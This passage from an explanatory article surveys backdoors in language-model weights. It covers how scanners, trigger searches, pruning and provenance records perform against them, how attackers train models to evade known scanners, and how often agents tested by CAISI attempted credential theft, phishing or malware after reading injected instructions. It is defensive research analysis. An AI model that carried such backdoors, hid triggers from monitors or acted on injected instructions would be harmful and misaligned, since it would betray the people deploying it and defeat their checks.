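| Tanveer | The weights; the original model helps | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, though all 17 were rated "suspicious" | Small edits to the weights |

Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. With 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Tanveer's scanner also rated the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", and no model received a better rating, so a buyer could learn nothing from that rating.

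Bulut's results changed sharply with small changes to the attack. The reviewer found none of 12 backdoors that altered a single character of a web address. It also found none of 48 backdoored adapters (small sets of added weights that many developers use instead of fine-tuning the whole model). A check that used fewer resources ran the base model and the update on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the update made more likely. With that list, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The defender didn't know the trigger, so the backdoors presumably affected the output slightly even without it.

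### Searching for the trigger

Another approach is to try many possible triggers and see which one causes harm. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this by building about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ranked about 24,000 candidate triggers by how often each produced the harmful behavior. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

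The researchers had put the trigger among the candidates themselves, which a real defender couldn't do. For a trigger of one token, a defender could simply try the whole vocabulary. Gemma 3, the small model that Bulut used, has 262,144 tokens. But that vocabulary allows

262,144³ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶

sequences of three tokens, far too many to try. Methods that used gradients to search more efficiently never recovered the planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, text that gets a model past its guardrails whether or not it has a backdoor.

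Hughes and colleagues also assume that the defender knows what harm to look for. The essay *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that this assumption is unavoidable, because models contain countless harmless behaviors that work like backdoors. For instance, a model that answers in Spanish when told to has learned to respond to a trigger. A search for every such trigger would produce endless false alarms.

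The assumption is reasonable for the accounts assistant, because the company can list most of what it fears, such as extra payments and uploaded records. Such a list is much harder to draw up for a general-purpose assistant.

Side effects can sometimes reveal a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, some backdoors that changed the model's tone shifted its score on a truthfulness test by up to 10 points compared with a clean version. The truthfulness test in *SilentCall* showed almost no such difference, so whether this clue appears depends on what the backdoor does.

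### What a scan result is worth

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind that Zeng and colleagues can detect, and someone scans 10,000 models. At the rates they measured, the scanner would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and 969 of the 9,990 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

A company that needs one model can choose another if the scanner flags its first choice, but a site that hosts a million models would have around 97,000 false alarms to investigate.

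A clean result is more useful in this example, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. That figure assumes the scanner covers every kind of backdoor in use. Nobody knows how common the uncovered kinds are, but if half the backdoored models had a kind that the scanner flagged no more often than clean models, the chance would fall only to about one in 1,800.

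Attackers can also prepare for a known scanner, a case that neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Bulut tested. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Khilar then tried attacks that anticipated the method. In eight models trained with an added penalty, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first at some individual location in each model's weights, which might help a defender who knew where to look.

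Hiding a backdoor also has drawbacks for the attacker. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to stay close to the original whenever the trigger was absent. This worked for several backdoors that changed a model's tone, but it mostly prevented models from learning backdoors that disable refusals, and it ruined the 8-billion-parameter model's general performance.

Microsoft recommends treating its scanner as one part of a broader defense, and Zeng and colleagues tell buyers to regard audits as evidence rather than guarantees. On these results, a clean scan is a good reason to prefer one downloaded model over another, but it doesn't justify relabeling the weights as trusted and letting the model make payments without other checks.

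### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company could also try to remove any backdoor that might be present, but some removal methods don't help because they need the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender can already produce the bad behavior at will.

Pruning, which deletes parts of a model, doesn't require knowing the trigger. It might work if a backdoor sits in a small part of the network while general ability is spread throughout. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this when they deleted half of the attention heads, one of the main components of a language model. The average success rate of backdoors that disable refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test.

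Pruning failed against backdoors that changed the model's tone. When the researchers deleted half the attention heads or half of another set of components, the backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, but the score on the knowledge test also fell, from 58% to about 44%. When they deleted 90% of the components, the backdoor succeeded 61% to 81% of the time, although the model did no better than chance on the knowledge test. Li and colleagues also found that removing the 20% of weights closest to zero was ineffective against their backdoored agents.

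*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. Different backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the dummy may also weaken the attacker's. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger but does need to guess the attacker's goal, because the dummy has to produce the same kind of behavior. For example, removing a dummy backdoor that makes the model issue extra payments might not affect one that makes it steal data.

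*BackFlush* (2026) also aims to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown, but it compares the suspect model with a clean one. A company with a suitable clean model might do better to use that model instead.

A company that doesn't know a backdoor's trigger will see the same normal behavior before and after applying any removal method, whether or not the method worked. Researchers can measure the result because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger.

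### What signatures and provenance records establish

A publisher can sign a model file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file came from that publisher and hasn't changed since it was signed. A provenance record adds the model's history, such as its base model, its training data and the people who altered it.

Signatures, like checksums, can't establish that a model's training was clean, because a publisher may sign a poisoned model, knowingly or not. Tanveer observes that sparse edits to a model's weights create risks that provenance checks don't cover.

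These records are still useful, because many people don't run the file the original developer released. Pallakonda and colleagues note that others quickly repackage popular models in compressed form for local use, and whoever does this has the same opportunity as the original publisher to add a backdoor. Compression changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. With a good record, a buyer could at least learn that a stranger produced the last version.

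Zeng and colleagues recommend that hosting sites and vendors compare each modified model with the base model its publisher declares. The researchers' attack makes large changes to a few weights, unlike fine-tuning and compression, which make small changes to many. The researchers also want sites to display a model's origin and audit status before download, and they warn buyers that popularity is not evidence of safety.

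Records also help after someone finds a backdoor, because they show which other models were built from the compromised one. Matsuoka compares withdrawing such a model to patching widely used software, but says it is harder because modified and offline copies may stay in use.

### Malicious files, add-ons and models that are easy to inject

News reports about dangerous models often concern malicious code rather than the weights. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code, which can run as soon as someone loads a model file, from poisoned weights. Attackers have certainly used malicious code. Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. Malware scanners are the main defense, but another company, ReversingLabs,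 later found model packages that evaded Hugging Face's scans. The altered chat templates described earlier also evaded them.

Malicious add-ons for agents are also in circulation. Matsuoka describes a study in which researchers examined 98,380 public skills, packages that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of them. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. In July 2025, an attacker tampered with an official release of Amazon's coding assistant for a popular code editor, adding instructions to delete local files and cloud resources. The instructions never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error.

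Some models have no known backdoor but are unusually easy to inject. CAISI tested how often agents attempted a harmful action after reading malicious instructions. Matsuoka gives these results:

| Model | Tried to steal credentials | Tried to send phishing messages | Tried to download or run malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 37% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss | 27% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (average) | 4% | 3% | 4% |

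The figures count all attempts, including those the tools prevented from succeeding. They are a good reason not to give DeepSeek R1-0528 access to a payment system, but they aren't evidence of sabotage. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, had the same rate for phishing. A company can also measure this weakness with an ordinary injection test before it deploys a model, but it can't test this way for a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know.

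### Trigger-like behavior in released models

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published the most suggestive report about a widely used model. It found that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt gave no political context, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The location was irrelevant to the programming task, so the effect resembled that of a trigger.

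CrowdStrike thought the model's worse behavior was more likely a side effect of training it to follow Chinese government rules on political topics than a backdoor planted by DeepSeek. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models, where narrow training on one kind of bad behavior led to other kinds.

The small size of the effect also suggests an accidental cause. The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* acted on nearly every triggered request, whereas mentioning Tibet added about eight percentage points to an already high rate of vulnerable code. An attacker would also have had little control over which flaws appeared. However, someone who wanted deniability might choose a small effect on purpose, so intent can't be ruled out. For a company deciding whether to use the model, the extra vulnerabilities matter more than their cause, and it should review the generated code either way.

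### Whether anyone has used a weight backdoor

Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no forensic confirmation of a weight backdoor in any released model. In November, Pogorelec (2026) described Zeng and colleagues' attack as a research demonstration in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. No confirmed attack appears to have become public since.

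Backdoored weights have, however, been available to download. Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face to show that this was possible. Two of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned also came from that site, where their names described them as backdoored. The closest to a real case is probably one that Banerjee and Aarne reported, in which text placed in public code repositories later helped users get past the guardrails of DeepSeek R1. Those users used the trigger knowingly, and no agent acted against an unsuspecting owner.

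The lack of a confirmed attack is weak evidence, because confirming one is difficult. Investigators would need the exact weights and a way to reproduce the trigger, and they would have to rule out other causes, such as an injected document or ordinary malware. A company that lost $5,000 to an unexplained payment might never look that closely. A backdoor set for a future date would not have caused a loss yet.

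Suppose that N attacks have happened and that each had an independent chance d of becoming publicly confirmed. The chance that the public would know of none is

(1 − d)ᴺ.

If the chance d that any one attack is confirmed were 5%, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten attacks had been confirmed, but only a 0.6% chance that none of 100 had. If d were 1%, the chance that none of 100 attacks had been confirmed would still be about 37%. The public record therefore makes widespread use of weight backdoors unlikely unless confirmation is very rare, but it is weak evidence about whether a handful of attacks have taken place.

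Attackers may also have had little need for weight backdoors so far. Malicious model files and add-ons are easier to make and work more reliably, and prompt injection doesn't require control over the model. If companies get better at blocking those attacks, weight backdoors will become more attractive, and a lack of known cases up to 2026 will be a poor guide to how often attackers use them.
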